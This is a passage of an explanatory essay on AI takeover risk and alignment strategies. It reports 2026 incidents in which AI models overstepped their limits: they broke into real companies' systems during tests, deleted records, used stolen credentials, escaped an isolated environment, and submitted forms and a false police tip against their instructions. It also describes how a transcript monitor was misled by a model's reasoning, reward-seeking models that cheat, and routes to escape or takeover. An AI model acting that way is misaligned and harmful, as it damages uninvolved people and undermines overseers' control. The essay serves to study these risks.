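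Carlsmith distinguishes motivation control, which shapes what an AI wants, from option control, which shapes what it can do. Societies use both against crime, by teaching children that stealing is wrong and by making theft difficult. An unconstrained release largely gives up option control, so safety has to come from the AGI's motivations.

In the extreme case, one AI has a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning it could take over the world. If it could do so easily and in many ways, it would have little reason to fear failure, and even a weak preference for more power might be enough to make it try. Carlsmith finds this worryingly plausible if AI advances very rapidly, though not certain, because other AI systems would already be almost as capable and could help people restrain it. He thinks it will be much harder to avoid a broader kind of vulnerability, in which humans stay in charge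 only because AI systems choose not to seek power or because efforts to restrict them succeed. If people relied on some AI systems to restrain others, the systems might cooperate against humans, or each might stop following instructions.

### What AI systems did outside their tests in 2026

Several AI models broke into real organisations' computers during cybersecurity tests in 2026. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published in September, Anthropic described four incidents involving different versions of Claude. In each, the model was instructed to find secret information hidden on another machine in a fictional scenario. It was told that it had no internet access, and it was given no limits on where it could search. The testing company, Irregular, had mistakenly left the internet connected. As is usual in such tests, Anthropic had also turned off the safeguards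 against hacking that it includes in its released models.

| Claude model | What it did | How Anthropic explained it |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | In four runs, attacked a real company with the same name as its fictional target, taking user data and deleting records | It recognised that the company was real but assumed that the exercise included it |
| Mythos 5 | Published the harmful package, then used credentials from one affected computer to enter a security company's database | It kept reasoning that it was in a simulation, despite strong evidence that it wasn't |
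| An internal research model | Broke into outside systems, then stopped | It first concluded that it was using a replica of the whole internet, then realised that its target was real |
| An early version of Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task | Anthropic had made only a preliminary assessment, which rated this incident no worse than the others |

In July, Anthropic called the first three incidents closer to operational failures than to alignment failures, because the models seemed to think they were in a simulation. In September, it said it had relied too much on what the models said they believed, and it blamed two kinds of misalignment as well as the faulty set-up. One was recklessness, which means continuing with a task even when this could cause harm. The other was biased reasoning, which means interpreting evidence in whatever way justifies continuing.

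The evidence for biased reasoning is strongest for Mythos 5. Researchers restarted the model from points in the original run and changed the evidence it saw. When they made it clearer that the internet was real, the model more often acknowledged that it might do harm, but it behaved much as before and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Separate copies that saw the same computer outputs without the earlier history were much more likely to conclude that the systems were real. In a simulated version of the task, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The research model may also have stopped by luck, since it continued the attack in most reruns.

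In Carlsmith's terms, these models could plan and act over long periods, in runs of about 10 to 34 hours, and had weak inhibitions. Mythos 5 even looked for money to pay for a phone number it needed to open an account, which is instrumental convergence on a small scale. But it sought the money to finish an assigned exercise, and Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned tasks, no coordination between models and no attempts to evade oversight. The incidents are therefore good evidence that an AI system may use harmful means to reach an ordinary goal, but little evidence of a drive to take over. Anthropic also agreed to let METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, investigate. Outside scrutiny is useful because Anthropic's first explanation was too generous.

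Containment failed in several places. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular noticed the open connection while the tests were running, and the two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached by the end of July hadn't detected the break-ins. Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, missed the fourth incident. A second search, of about 481 million, found no others of similar severity. When Anthropic tested a monitoring system that reviews transcripts afterwards, the system flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to treat everything as simulated. When researchers removed the reasoning, the figure rose to about 50%. Anthropic says its newer live monitors reliably catch such behaviour.

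Irregular's mistake affected other developers too. Meta confirmed in August that one of its models had exploited a security weakness in another company's service during a test. *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (Gold, 2026) identified the model as Muse Spark and cited a report that it had changed that company's internal system. Meta blamed the faulty set-up, and Irregular said that the model had not escaped from a secure environment or done anything sophisticated.

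Google's Gemini entered three companies' systems during a cybersecurity test in May. In one case, according to The Business Times' *Google joins OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta in disclosing AI hacks*, its instructions were to retrieve information from a fictional company that shared its name with a real one. Google said the model treated the sites as part of the test and stopped in all three cases. ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026) adds that Google didn't consider this a case of the model acting against its training. Google saw no need for a public announcement because, in its view, its safety checks had worked as intended. But those checks took effect only after the model had entered the companies' systems.

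Some incidents had causes other than a faulty connection. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of an isolated test environment through a previously unknown flaw and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, testers deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access. The model then took a series of unauthorised actions, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Better isolation would have prevented most of the year's incidents, but it isn't enough for systems that need the internet to do their work.

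Milder problems also occurred outside hacking tests. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes Claude models that worked around restrictions on data, ran commands on an outside server and submitted sensitive forms on real websites, some of which belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged the impact minimal and the behaviour much less serious than the earlier break-ins. It described most cases as "persistence", which means working around an obstacle instead of stopping when the model can't do a task as specified.

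Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* gives several examples. In one evaluation, Claude Haiku 4.5 was instructed to stop before the final submission of a form, but it submitted forms several times because it expected another confirmation page. In another, the same model had to invent and perform example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. Its instructions ruled out logging in or sharing personal information but didn't mention forms. On a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, it sent a false tip claiming to have seen someone who matched a description, although the page described no suspect. Anthropic thought the model was producing sample content and not trying to deceive anyone. The site marked the tip as spam, so it did little damage, but Anthropic took more than two months to find it. The police called the delay in detecting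 and reporting it "unacceptable".

### Flawed values, ruthless competitors and malicious users

An AGI could do great harm without seeking power. One danger is that almost every decision might depend on a single flawed set of values. Suppose 1,000 officials each have a 1% chance of misjudging an important question. If their errors are independent, about ten of them will get it wrong and the others can overrule them. If 1,000 copies of one AGI make the decision instead, there is a 1% chance that they will all be wrong, with nobody left to overrule them.

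A flaw in an AGI's values might be hard to see in advance. An AGI that gave great weight to harm in the distant future might block a useful medicine everywhere because of a tiny risk to people not yet born. People with strange values have to persuade or outvote everyone else to get their way, but an unconstrained AGI might not have to. If it also resisted correction, its mistake would become a form of lock-in.

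Competition could make the values of AI systems worse. Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5, one of them with exercises that rewarded the model for accepting a legitimate obstacle instead of getting round it. Employees found the other version much more usable, so Anthropic chose that one. Anthropic also had weak evidence that the exercises made the model lazy, and its tests showed only a small difference in alignment. It now considers the choice a mistake that probably contributed to the model's unusual misalignment. The company was trying to please its users and unintentionally selected the less cautious system.

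Among released AGIs, the same selection could happen without any company choosing it. Suppose ruthless systems start as 1% of all copies, but cheating helps them earn more and pay for more copies. If their numbers rose by 5% a month relative to the others, they would make up half of all copies in just under eight years, or in about 11 months at 50% a month. Ruthlessness isn't always profitable. Customers may avoid systems that cheat, and other AIs may refuse to deal with them, but both defences depend on someone noticing the cheating. Even if every system stayed honest, competition could gradually reduce human influence as people left more decisions to AI.

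Malicious people are a more familiar danger. In November 2025, Anthropic said it had stopped what it called the first documented large-scale cyberattack run mostly by AI (Smith, 2025). Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes misuse of Claude between December 2025 and August 2026 in seven areas, including cyberattacks, influence operations, surveillance, fraud and biology. In each case study, Anthropic disrupted the activity and used what it learned to improve its safeguards.

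When people use Claude through Anthropic's own service, Anthropic can watch for misuse and cut off access. The developer of an open-weight AGI could not do this to someone running a copy at home. It could publish an improved version, but a criminal could keep using the old one. Aligning the AGI with its user's intentions would not protect against such a user.

### Doubts that humans would lose power

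In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, the philosopher Adam Bales questions a step that many arguments about takeover skip. He assumes that AI systems will gain a great deal of power and won't care about human flourishing, then asks whether humans would therefore lose power. This doesn't follow immediately, because "power" can mean either the ability to do things (power-to) or the ability to make others do what they otherwise wouldn't (power-over). A researcher who cures cancer gains power-to, and so do the patients. Instrumental convergence gives AI systems a reason to seek power-to, which they could often gain without taking anything from anyone.

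Bales considers three ways in which humans might lose power. In domination, AI systems have illegitimate power over people. In incapacitation, people can no longer build good lives for themselves, perhaps because they lack food or shelter. In disenfranchisement, humanity loses its influence over the direction of civilisation. These can occur separately. For example, if AI systems left people most of Earth's resources and took the rest of the galaxy, humans could live well but would have little say in the future of civilisation as a whole.

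An AI might seek power over people because it wanted their labour or feared their interference. Bales points out that this requires capabilities in a "Goldilocks zone". The system would have to be strong enough to control people, but a very strong one might do all the work itself and have nothing to fear from them, so it might leave them alone. AI could pass through this zone as it becomes more capable, though people might lose power only temporarily, or the zone might not exist at all.

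Even inside the zone, an AI might do better by trading with people than by using force. Countries often get what they want from each other through trade, because war harms even the winner. An AI that attacked humans would risk retaliation, and people could use other AI systems to fight back. In the inequality above, good opportunities for trade raise *S* and the threat of retaliation raises *F*, so both make going rogue less attractive.

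This is a good argument about AI systems that are only somewhat more capable than people. It weakens as the systems improve, because trade protects humans only while they have something to offer, and the threat of retaliation deters an AI only while retaliation might succeed. Bales acknowledges that trade can also be a means of control. An AI that had no use for people could still harm them by taking resources they need, and doing so would not require a Goldilocks zone or any wish to rule.

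How many resources an AGI took would depend mainly on its goals. Bales contrasts a system that advises on a single share purchase within the next minute with one that tries to make as much money as possible. The first needs few resources, so it would have little reason to take them from people or to control civilisation, while the second might never have enough. Bales considers it an open question whether AI systems will develop such broad goals, but he guesses that they won't seek power insatiably.

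He concludes that the case for radical disempowerment is fairly strong if one accepts the assumptions of Bostrom and the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who imagine vastly superhuman systems with unlimited goals, but he finds the arguments for those assumptions speculative. However, a released AGI could get its goals from users as well as from training. Anyone with a copy could tell it to make as much money as possible, and some people certainly would.

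## The case for AI that helps while humans decide

Developers could avoid some of these dangers by keeping an AGI on their own computers, training it to do what people ask, and letting people choose the goals. Byrnes calls such systems "helper AIs" and thinks most people at the companies that make large language models have something like this in mind. A few see helpers as the permanent arrangement, but more hope that people with good helpers will solve the remaining problems and then decide what to do next.

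### Why people might keep the direction to themselves

A helper's aim is easier to specify than what is best for the world. Suppose a city asks an AI to plan its flood defences. A helper has to find out what the council wants, which it can do by reading past decisions and asking questions. An AI meant to do whatever is best would have to decide for itself how much a wetland is worth compared with 300 houses, and how much to spend on people who haven't been born yet. Getting a helper to pursue its aim reliably is still hard.

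People can also correct a helper, even when the mistake lies in its goals. Richard Juggins, who writes about AI safety, prefers what he calls a fully dynamic target, meaning that humans can always change what AI systems are trying to do. The alternatives are to give an AI a fixed set of values or a fixed procedure for working out its own. In *What Success Might Look Like*, he argues that human values are vague and keep changing, so choosing a fixed target is unwise. People who keep control can still adopt an excellent fixed target if somebody finds one later, but they may be unable to go back if they commit to one too early.

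Helpers could also do much of the research that would make later systems safe. In *Giving AIs safe motivations*, Carlsmith (2025) starts from an AI that follows instructions in situations where it couldn't successfully go rogue, and he expects automated alignment research to play a large part in the steps after that. Governments could use helpers to inspect data centres or to draft and test rules. But a flawed helper might do flawed safety research. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, calls AI an "incredibly valuable tool" for alignment research but warns that people may not be able to trust its work (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Being Against Handoverism*).

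### Assistants that act on instructions

The most familiar kind of helper is a corrigible assistant, which takes instructions, does the work itself, and lets people interrupt or retrain it. OpenAI described such an assistant on 29 October 2026, when it revised its Model Spec, the public document that sets out how it wants its models to behave. The new version's five values are faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Faithfulness to intent is the foundation, and it requires models to understand what people intend and value, not just follow instructions literally, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*. OpenAI sets the outer boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the work within the limits set by both, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates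 Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026).

The difficult cases are those where a model's assessment of what is best for the user conflicts with the user's request. In the Spec's example of an angry email, a model may point out that the user could regret sending it, but shouldn't treat that prediction as a decision the user has made. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz discusses a user who tells the model not to let them order sweets on impulse and later asks for a lava cake. Under OpenAI's rule, the model should check with the user, then order the cake if they explicitly override the earlier instruction. Mowshowitz thinks people should be able to bind themselves more firmly than this. The same question would matter more if a country wanted its AI systems to uphold a constitution against a later government.

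The revised Spec also has a new oversight section that requires models to support correction and shutdown and to report any disagreements. Another rule requires them to treat the side effects of their actions as real even if the task looks like a simulation. The assumption that a task was simulated contributed to several of the 2026 break-ins. OpenAI acknowledges that its models don't yet fully match the document.

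It is unclear whether this kind of obedience would last in a much more capable system. A corrigible superintelligence would have to accept constraints that it could overcome. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) considers the possibility that it would value accepting them, but developers would first have to solve alignment for that value. It might instead conclude on its own that keeping people's trust was useful, but that reason would hold only as long as the trust stayed useful. Human precedents aren't encouraging. Roman dictators were supposed to give back their emergency powers, and arrangements of this kind tended to expand when any of the conditions that kept them stable weakened.

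Present training methods may also fail to give models the simple goal of doing what people ask. In his November 2026 lectures, Paul Christiano argued that these methods produce models that pursue high scores and increasingly cheat or manipulate people to get them (Christiano, 2026, *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*). When developers penalise the cheating, models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly. His warning is serious because he helped to invent one of the main training methods. One advantage of corrigible assistants is that some of what people want from them is fairly easy to test. It is easier to check whether a system stopped when told to than whether it acted for the good of humanity, though a system could pass many such tests and still resist when the stakes were higher.

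### Scientist AI

Some researchers would rather build a system that has no goals in the world at all. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, propose a "Scientist AI" with two parts. One part is a world model, which generates theories that could explain the available data. The other is an inference machine, which uses the theories to answer questions with probabilities. In standard notation, the chance of an answer *y* to a question *x*, given data *D*, is

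*P*(*y* | *x*, *D*) = Σ *P*(*y* | *x*, *θ*) *P*(*θ* | *D*)

where the sum runs over every theory *θ* and gives more weight to theories that explain the data better. Suppose someone asks whether a new drug will damage patients' livers. One theory, with a probability of 90%, implies a 2% chance of damage, and another, with a probability of 10%, implies a 50% chance. The answer is 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 50%, or 6.8%. A system that relied only on its favourite theory would report 2% and miss most of the danger.

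An agent chooses actions based on their expected results. If its goal were to get the drug approved, it would have a reason to report 2% regardless of the evidence. Scientist AI's training would instead reward it for matching the correct probability, whatever happened to the drug afterwards. A chatbot that developers have merely forbidden to act may still have goals it learned from imitating people or pursuing rewards.

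A prediction can still affect what happens. If a respected system forecast that a bank would fail, customers might withdraw their money and make the forecast come true. To avoid this, Bengio and colleagues suggest asking for predictions about an imagined world in which the system doesn't exist or has no effect on anything else. This removes one way the system might steer events, but it makes the predictions somewhat less accurate, because the bank's real customers do hear forecasts.

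Bengio and colleagues expect Scientist AI to become safer with more computing power, because that brings it closer to the single best solution to its training objective. Agents, by contrast, have shown more deceptive behaviour as developers trained them with more computing power. This expectation about Scientist AI is theoretical, however, and any real system would only approximate the best solution. It could be very accurate on average and still be badly wrong about rare, dangerous questions.

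Those are the questions that matter most when Scientist AI is used to check other AI systems, one of its main uses. An agent would propose an action, Scientist AI would estimate the probability of various harms, and the action would go ahead only if the probability was below a set limit. People would decide in advance what counts as harm and how much risk to accept, so the checks could run at machine speed.

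The limit would have to be very low. If an agent took a million actions a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of disaster, the chance of at least one disaster would be 63% every day. Keeping that chance below 1% a year would require a limit of about one in 36 billion for each action, and it would be hard to check whether a system's estimates were accurate at such small probabilities. Judging whole plans instead of single actions would help, because there are far fewer plans than actions.

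Scientist AI could also provide many benefits directly by proposing hypotheses and designing experiments, which people or limited machines would then carry out. But there would still be economic pressure to build agents, and somebody could turn Scientist AI into one by repeatedly asking it which action was most likely to achieve a goal and then automatically taking that action. The proposal therefore needs rules about what people may connect the system to, as well as a safe design.

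### Directing systems that people can't follow

Juggins imagines a later stage in which people direct superintelligences whose work they can't understand in detail. Alice runs a company that maintains a superintelligence called SuperMind, and her assistant, Bob, is one of its billions of copies. Every night Bob studies the company's research and builds demonstrations to explain it. Alice questions him for a few hours each morning, then makes the important decisions herself.

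She can do this because she judges the work by its effects on things she knows about. Juggins compares her to a consumer who couldn't build a phone but can usually tell when one doesn't work. To give useful instructions, people have to describe the result they want and leave the method to the AI. Someone who wants more customers, for example, should say so instead of dictating the design of an advertisement.

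The rest of society supports this arrangement. A human-led international institution sets the rules for nearly all powerful AI systems, including strict laws that no user can override, such as a ban on making dangerous pathogens. Within those laws, the AIs' main aim is to follow instructions. People review an AI's behaviour both at the time and long afterwards, so it can't succeed just by pleasing its user in the moment. AIs from a different company check Bob's work, and a human liaison officer, Charlie, asks him about his intentions.

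Juggins acknowledges that a superintelligence that set out to deceive Charlie would succeed. The other AIs protect against this, and Charlie's approval is meant mainly to keep the AIs' values close to human ones as the world changes. The human role therefore depends on most of the AIs already being honest, and Juggins assumes from the start that people have solved the technical and political problems. He offers the scenario as a goal and doesn't try to show how to reach it.

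His consumer analogy works well for quick, visible effects but less well for slow or hidden ones. Consumers learn from scientists and regulators that, for example, a chemical causes cancer after 20 years. In Alice's world, the AIs would do that science too, and they would control most of what people know about the outside world. She could ask a rival company's AI for a second opinion, but this would help only if the two AIs didn't share the same flaw.

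| | Corrigible assistant | Scientist AI | Juggins's society |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who acts? | The AI, on instructions | People, or agents that it checks | Billions of AIs, within common rules |
| What must people judge? | Whether the work matches their request | How much risk to accept, and what to do with the answers | Whether the results are good for them |
| What has to hold as AI improves? | Willingness to accept correction | Accurate estimates and no hidden goals | Honesty among most AIs, and effort by people |

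### Close supervision or full speed

Byrnes thinks people often picture helper AI inconsistently. When asked whether it would be safe, they imagine humans supervising it very closely. When asked whether it would be useful, or could compete with less restricted systems, they imagine it thinking and learning at full machine speed, so their two answers may describe different systems.

A helper that works 50 times as fast as its supervisor would do 2,000 hours' worth of human work in a 40-hour week. If the supervisor can carefully check five hours' worth in an hour, they can check 200 hours' worth that week, or 10% of the total. They can make the helper safer by slowing it to a tenth of its speed so that they can check everything, or keep it more useful by leaving 90% of its work unchecked, but they can't do both.

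The best reply is to state how much supervision each kind of work will get, and to use the same figure in claims about both safety and speed. The earlier calculation using Amdahl's law showed that review adds relatively little delay where experiments take most of the time, as in medicine. People can also control a system without approving everything it does. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* recommends limited permissions, automated monitoring and response procedures tested in advance. These would let an AI helper work quickly within fixed limits, although people would then have to trust the automated monitoring.

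A harder problem is that no sharp line separates a helper from an autonomous AI, so competition could quickly push the usual level of supervision towards zero. Byrnes also worries that somebody would eventually build a ruthless, power-seeking AGI, and that people with closely supervised helpers couldn't defend themselves against it. This is probably his biggest reason for doubting the approach, though he accepts that reasonable people disagree. If most developers were careful, their helpers would have far more computing power than a single rogue system, which might make up for the helpers being slower. Helpers could also find and fix weaknesses before such a system appeared.

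In Cognitive Revolution's *Controlling Tools or Aligning Creatures?*, the technology entrepreneur Emmett Shear argues that if AI systems are beings with their own values and perhaps experiences, controlling them as developers do now could amount to slavery. Byrnes adds that this belief could cause trouble even if false, because people who held it might try to set AI systems free. Shear's moral objection may apply less to Scientist AI than to an assistant, because Scientist AI's designers intend it to have no goals that anyone could frustrate.

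### Would a superintelligence absorb power?

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who directs the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from AI, believes people could not direct a superintelligence at all. In *Control Inversion* (2025), he argues that more capable and autonomous AI will increasingly take power from the people who use it, unlike ordinary tools, which give their users more. He illustrates this with a chief executive who experiences time at one-fiftieth of the company's speed. While the chief executive sleeps for eight hours, the company gets through 400 hours, or ten working weeks. Clark (2025) explains in *Import AI 435* that even well-meaning staff will find ways to work around someone who is nearly always unavailable.

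Aguirre says that meaningful human control requires five properties, and the slow chief executive would have trouble with all of them.

| Property | What people must be able to do | How the slow chief executive might lose it |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehensibility | Understand what the AI is doing and why | Every report is out of date before the chief executive finishes it |
| Goal modification | Change what it is trying to achieve | Staff have made months of commitments to the old goal |
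| Behavioural boundaries | Limit what it may do | Staff keep meeting situations that the rules don't cover |
| Decision override | Reverse a particular decision | Hundreds of later decisions already depend on it |
| Emergency shutdown | Turn it off | Too many people rely on the company staying open |

He gives three arguments that people could not keep these properties. One is that control is adversarial, because it puts people in conflict with something faster and more strategic than they are, so the constraints they start with will not last. This is persuasive about a superintelligence that wants to escape, but supporters of helper AI hope to build a corrigible one that doesn't want to escape and so would not be an adversary. The computer scientist Boaz Barak, whose views Mowshowitz also discusses, adds that aligned AIs could monitor other AIs and keep dangerous ones too weak to threaten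 the world, as long as the aligned ones stayed ahead.

Aguirre would answer that this replaces control with alignment. In an interview on the podcast Clearer Thinking (2025), he pointed out that parents try hard to keep their children safe, but the children don't control them. If people are safe only because a superintelligence is willing to obey, they can't make it obey if it becomes unwilling. The distinction is useful, but it doesn't show that willing obedience is impossible or worthless. It mostly shows how much depends on training, and Christiano's evidence about training is discouraging.

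Aguirre's second argument is that controlling even a perfectly aligned superintelligence would be impossible or meaningless, because it would differ so much from people in speed, complexity and depth of thought. He imagines working a thousand times faster than the person who has asked him to invent a fusion reactor. He would like to know whether the reactor should produce 10 gigawatts or 100, but the answer would take so long that he would probably decide for himself.

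People may be able to direct an AI's work by answering relatively few questions. Someone who answers 100 yes-or-no questions can pick out one plan from about 10^30, so even a slow supervisor could steer a very complicated project if the questions were good. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) defines control as setting goals and achieving them, without requiring people to dictate what other things do. By that definition, a patient can control a treatment without following every step of the surgery. But the AI would write the questions, and it could leave out options that the person would have preferred.

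Speed also affects some of the five properties more than others. People would find it very hard to understand every decision or reverse it in time, but they can set boundaries in advance and have fast, simple machines enforce them. Aguirre allows that controlled superintelligence might be possible in theory if developers used systems with mathematical proofs of their behaviour and expanded their abilities gradually, though this would require an almost complete reversal of current practice. His second argument therefore seems too strong as a claim about every possible design, but it is a good reason to doubt that someone in Alice's position would control very much.

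The third argument is that control weakens even where it is technically possible, because companies race one another, customers want to delegate more, and autonomous systems might spread by themselves. This argument has the most evidence behind it, since companies are already making their systems more agentic and several of those systems broke into outside computers in 2026. It also describes the problem that people could do the most about, because laws and agreements can change how companies compete. Barak accepts that his approach would need a cap on the rate of progress, and he doesn't know a good way to set one.

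Aguirre concludes that if nobody can keep control of a superintelligence, winning the race brings no lasting gain and only determines who introduces an uncontrollable power into the world. This conclusion might help such agreements, because rivals who believed it would have a selfish reason to stop. But a company or government confident in its own helpers would keep going.

### Losing influence without a revolt

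Aguirre is concerned with superintelligence, but people could lose their influence to much less capable systems that never disobey. Kulveit and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that economies, states and cultures have served human interests partly because they needed human participation. Employers need workers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers, so both have reasons to keep people reasonably healthy and content. Those reasons weaken as AI becomes a cheaper or better replacement for people in nearly every role.

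Suppose institutions transfer to AI a tenth of people's remaining decisions each year. After 20 years, people would make only 12% of the decisions they make now, though no single year's change would have looked like a handover. This could happen even if every AI system followed its instructions exactly. A company would automate its accounts to save money, a ministry would automate some of its work to shorten queues, and voters who objected might find that AI systems also wrote most of the news and advised most of the politicians. *The risk of gradual disempowerment from AI* describes this as a vicious cycle of voluntary transfers and finds no good solution.

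One reply is that people would still own the machines and have the vote. Many retired people live well without working because they have savings and legal rights. But governments that don't depend on their citizens' taxes, such as some funded by oil, often treat those citizens badly, and a vote is useful only while officials respect it. Ownership might protect people for longer if it were widely shared, because a government would then have to deal with millions of owners instead of a few companies.

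People could also reserve some decisions for themselves. Amodei distinguishes between letting AI do whole tasks, such as designing a cancer drug, and letting it govern, which he considers a terrible idea even if it would govern more efficiently. Common Dreams's *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reports that Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, also rejected a "handover" of society to AI in November 2026. The distinction is less clear in intermediate cases. If an AI prepares a hospital's budget and the managers always approve it, the AI is doing a kind of governing. The hospital could make sure it could still switch the AI off by regularly running a department without it, just as it tests its emergency generators.

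AI helpers might make gradual disempowerment easier to solve, because they could show people how their own influence was changing and help them negotiate a response. In the society Juggins describes, Bob would complain if Alice stopped paying attention to his demonstrations. The case for gradual disempowerment is mainly reasoning about incentives, and only small experiments show that people check AI less carefully when checking takes effort. Still, training each AI to obey its user does nothing to prevent gradual disempowerment, since the harm comes from many people's separate choices.

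### Who commands the helpers

AI helpers that worked perfectly would give enormous power to whoever they obeyed. Rulers have always needed other people to carry out their orders, and those people can refuse. Suppose an illegal seizure of power needs the help of 200 officials and soldiers, each with an independent 2% chance of refusing or warning the public. The chance that all 200 go along is just under 2%. If obedient AI systems do the same jobs, the leader doesn't need to persuade anyone, and the plan's success depends on one person's intentions.

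Byrnes considers a dictator with a brilliant, loyal helper. Giving the dictator's opponents brilliant helpers as well would solve this only if access were fairly equal, and the owner of the largest data centres could run far more copies than anybody else. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI says that it opposes AI "whose benefits or control are concentrated in the hands of a few". However, the highest-level instructions to its models come only from the Spec, which OpenAI writes. Publishing the Spec lets outsiders compare the models' behaviour with its rules, which is some protection against a company that quietly changes the rules.

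Juggins would give the highest authority to an international institution based on values that all the powerful countries could accept, beginning with respect for one another's security. This is better than giving it to one company, but in his scenario only a few countries have real power. Whoever captured the institution could change the rules for nearly every powerful AI in the world, and a bad set of rules might become locked in.

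Developers could train helpers to refuse some orders even from the people at the top, such as an order to help cancel an election. The helpers would then have to judge which orders are illegitimate, and so would lose some of the simplicity that made them attractive. The refusal also conflicts with corrigibility, because a leader with the right to retrain the helpers could train them to stop refusing.

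Requiring several independent bodies to approve any retraining would make this harder. If three bodies each had a 5% chance of supporting an abuse of power, all three would support it about 0.01% of the time. But if each also had a 5% chance of wrongly blocking an urgent correction, at least one would block it about 14% of the time. Requiring only two approvals out of three would cut that risk to about 0.7%, but it would also raise the risk of approving an abuse to about 0.7%. These figures assume that the bodies decide independently, but a leader who already commanded the most capable helpers would be well placed to pressure all three.

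## The case for giving authority to an AI that shares human values

Safeguards on an obedient AI depend on the people who give the orders, and those people may be slow, foolish or corrupt. Some writers think it would be better to build an AI with good values of its own and give it the authority to act on them. Bostrom calls such an AI a sovereign. If this worked, it would avoid stagnation because the AI's plans wouldn't have to wait for human review, and people would be safe because the AI's values were good, even if they couldn't control it.

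Byrnes describes a range of possible systems, from a servant that does whatever wins immediate approval, to a "parent AI" that cares about a person's opinion but might overrule it for their own good, to an "independent AI" that could manage well without ever meeting a human. He thinks autonomous AIs with good values would be more likely than helper AIs to stop a ruthless AGI, because they could invent technology and improve themselves without waiting for people. But he expects that within years of their arrival, humans would have no influence over the future except where the AIs chose to consult or protect them, so almost everything would depend on what the AIs valued.

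### Coherent extrapolated volition

Programmers who wrote a list of values for an AI might leave something out or be wrong about what matters. The ancient Greeks, for example, might have told a superintelligence to bring about glorious deaths in battle. Yudkowsky (2004) proposed in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* that an AI should instead work out what humanity would want under better conditions and act on that.

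Suppose Fred wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. He asks for box A because he guesses the diamond is there, but the AI knows it is in box B. Fred's decision is to take box A, but his volition, as Yudkowsky uses the word, is to have box B, because he would choose it if he knew where the diamond was.

Other wishes change through reflection. Suppose Fred decides to kill Steve and says it is because Steve hurts people. In fact Fred hates Steve, though he also believes that hatred never justifies killing and hopes to become less hateful. If he did, his earlier plan would horrify him. Yudkowsky therefore doesn't count killing Steve as part of Fred's volition.

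The AI would predict how everyone's wishes would change if they knew more, thought faster, were closer to the people they wished to be, and had developed together instead of alone. Yudkowsky names three ways this could go wrong. "Spread" means the prediction is uncertain, and "muddle" means a person's wishes contradict each other. "Distance" is how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as they are now. Fred would quickly accept the correction about the boxes, but he might need a lot of persuading about Steve, and he might not be able to understand some more distant conclusions at all.

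The AI would act where people's extrapolated wishes agreed, weighted by strength. If 60 people had a weak preference worth 1 unit each and 10 had an opposing preference worth 8 units each, the minority would win by 80 to 60. Yudkowsky later suggests, in *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, that a few people who strongly opposed cruelty to animals could prevent it, because few others would care much about continuing it. Where wishes didn't agree, the AI would leave people alone. For example, it would stop a rogue AI from killing everyone but wouldn't interfere with people's choice of pizza toppings.

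Yudkowsky's first version also required the AI to have much stronger evidence before making something happen than before preventing it. If people's distant future selves would probably treasure cheesecake for reasons nobody today could understand, the AI shouldn't push people to eat it, but it probably should stop them from destroying it. Later in the same essay, he moved these rules out of the starting design because they might make early mistakes harder to undo.

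The starting design matters less if the AI can replace it. Yudkowsky wanted the AI to work out what kind of system people would want. The answer might be a constitution, a different AI or no AI at all, in which case it would shut itself down. It would also look ahead for decisions people would later regret. This is his answer to lock-in, but it works only if the AI predicts people's wishes correctly. The same error that led to a bad decision could also keep the AI from foreseeing people's objections to it.

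People could inspect the AI's conclusions before letting it act, but this would bring back some of the prejudices that the method is supposed to correct. Ancient Greeks, for example, might have rejected a good result because it contained too few glorious deaths. Without inspection, people would have to rely on the programmers to get the method right the first time.

The method of combining people's wishes could also fail badly. In one proposal, based on an idea of Bostrom's, people's extrapolated selves negotiate, and if they can't agree, one of them, chosen at random, decides everything. Thomas Cederborg found a serious flaw in it. Suppose 1% of people want everyone else to suffer, and the future they want is 100 times as bad as a good future is good. The expected value of a random choice is 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01, slightly worse than no future at all. To avoid that choice, the other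 99% would have reason to give this small group almost anything it demanded.

Yudkowsky accepted this criticism in 2023. He added that anyone who couldn't reliably spot such a flaw, possibly including himself, wasn't reliable enough to build the system. In 2004 he had planned to use extrapolated volition in the first superintelligence. He later advised against this because extrapolated volition needs an open-ended mission and depends on difficult ideas, such as what it means to "know more".

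To make their case, supporters of extrapolated volition would have to show that different reasonable versions of the method reach similar conclusions. Yudkowsky acknowledges that the versions might reach different ones. If they did, the programmers' choice of version would partly decide humanity's future, which he was trying to avoid.

### Giving AGI human social instincts

Byrnes would start from the drives that help produce human values. In *Intro to brain-like AGI safety 12. Two paths forward*, he distinguishes "controlled AGI", which designers build to pursue a specific aim, from "social-instinct AGI", which would have innate drives similar to those behind human kindness.

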